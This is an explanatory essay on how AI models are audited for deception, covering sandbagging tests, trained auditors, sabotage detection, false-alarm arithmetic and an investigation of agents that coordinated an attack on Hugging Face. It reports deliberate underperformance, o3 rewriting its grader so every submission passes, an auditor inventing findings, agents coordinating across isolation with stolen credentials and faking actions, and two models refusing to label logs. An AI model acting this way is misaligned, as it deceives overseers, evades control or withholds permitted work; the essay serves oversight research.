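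Models trained to deceive are a harder test than models only instructed to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Methods that looked only at outputs failed because the deceptive models imitated a weaker model well.

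Every test for deception also needs honest cases, or an overseer can succeed by accusing everyone. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to find hidden behaviours they had planted in other models. With their first rewards, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings. They kept false alarms low by changing the reward and adding models with nothing planted. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Training for the task can therefore make up for a gap in general ability, at least when someone knows what kind of behaviour to plant.

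Planted flaws can also test whether help makes an overseer better at detecting them. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of AI safety research code, some of it subtly sabotaged. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge. When the search was divided among many agents, each looking for a particular kind of sabotage, the chance of ranking a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one rose by about nine percentage points. The researchers say this gain is within the noise. The benchmark draws on only nine published papers, so even a real improvement of that size would be hard to confirm.

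### Auditing when misbehaviour is rare

An auditor that does well on a balanced test can still raise many false alarms in use. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had models audit AI agents' logs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour in the logs. When the auditors were set to wrongly flag 5% of clean logs, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) and about 80% of the sandbagging.

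In one log, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and it described the plan in its reasoning. Every auditor caught this. The sandbagging cases are less realistic because most came from models that had been told to sabotage tasks, and those instructions were then edited out of the models' reasoning. Hall and Thompson tried two stronger auditors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. An experiment should count refusals too, since an overseer that refuses gives no protection.

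Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 logs contain misbehaviour. An auditor that catches 98% of it and wrongly flags 5% of clean logs will flag 98 bad logs and 495 clean ones, or about five false alarms for each real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects the share of flagged logs for the auditor's known mistakes:

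share of bad logs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the auditor flags 5.93% of the logs, and the formula gives the true rate of (0.0593 − 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.05), or 1%. But if the auditor wrongly flags 6% of clean logs in a new setting instead of 5%, the estimate is 2.1%, more than twice the true rate. Even an estimate of the average therefore needs some human labels from the setting where the auditor will work.

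### What investigators can check without an answer key

Investigators of a real incident start without such labels. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days.

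The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, and the investigators had to take much of it on trust. The investigators found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time and expected that others remained. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. According to the news site Semafor, one analyst failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". This "board" was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

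About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators didn't notice the analysts lying, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it. A judge from another developer would have reduced this risk, though not the risk of mistakes that capable models share.

METR and Redwood Research could still check whether their records were complete without knowing everything that had happened. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If a random sample of 100 contains no gaps, the true share of gaps is probably below 3%. Nobody has to judge what a message means to run this check, but it doesn't show that the records are accurate. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents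 had faked, apparently as small tests.

If a person rechecks 300 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. This works only if the person can tell whether a verdict is right, which can be hard. METR and Redwood Research found that short excerpts were difficult to interpret without a lot of context.

Developers could also mix in transcripts with known misbehaviour and count how many the AI analysts report. This would measure the catch rate on the same kind of material, as long as the planted cases are as subtle as the real ones. The rate may not hold for long. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on its pre-release tests of models. Developers would therefore need to repeat the test with each new generator.
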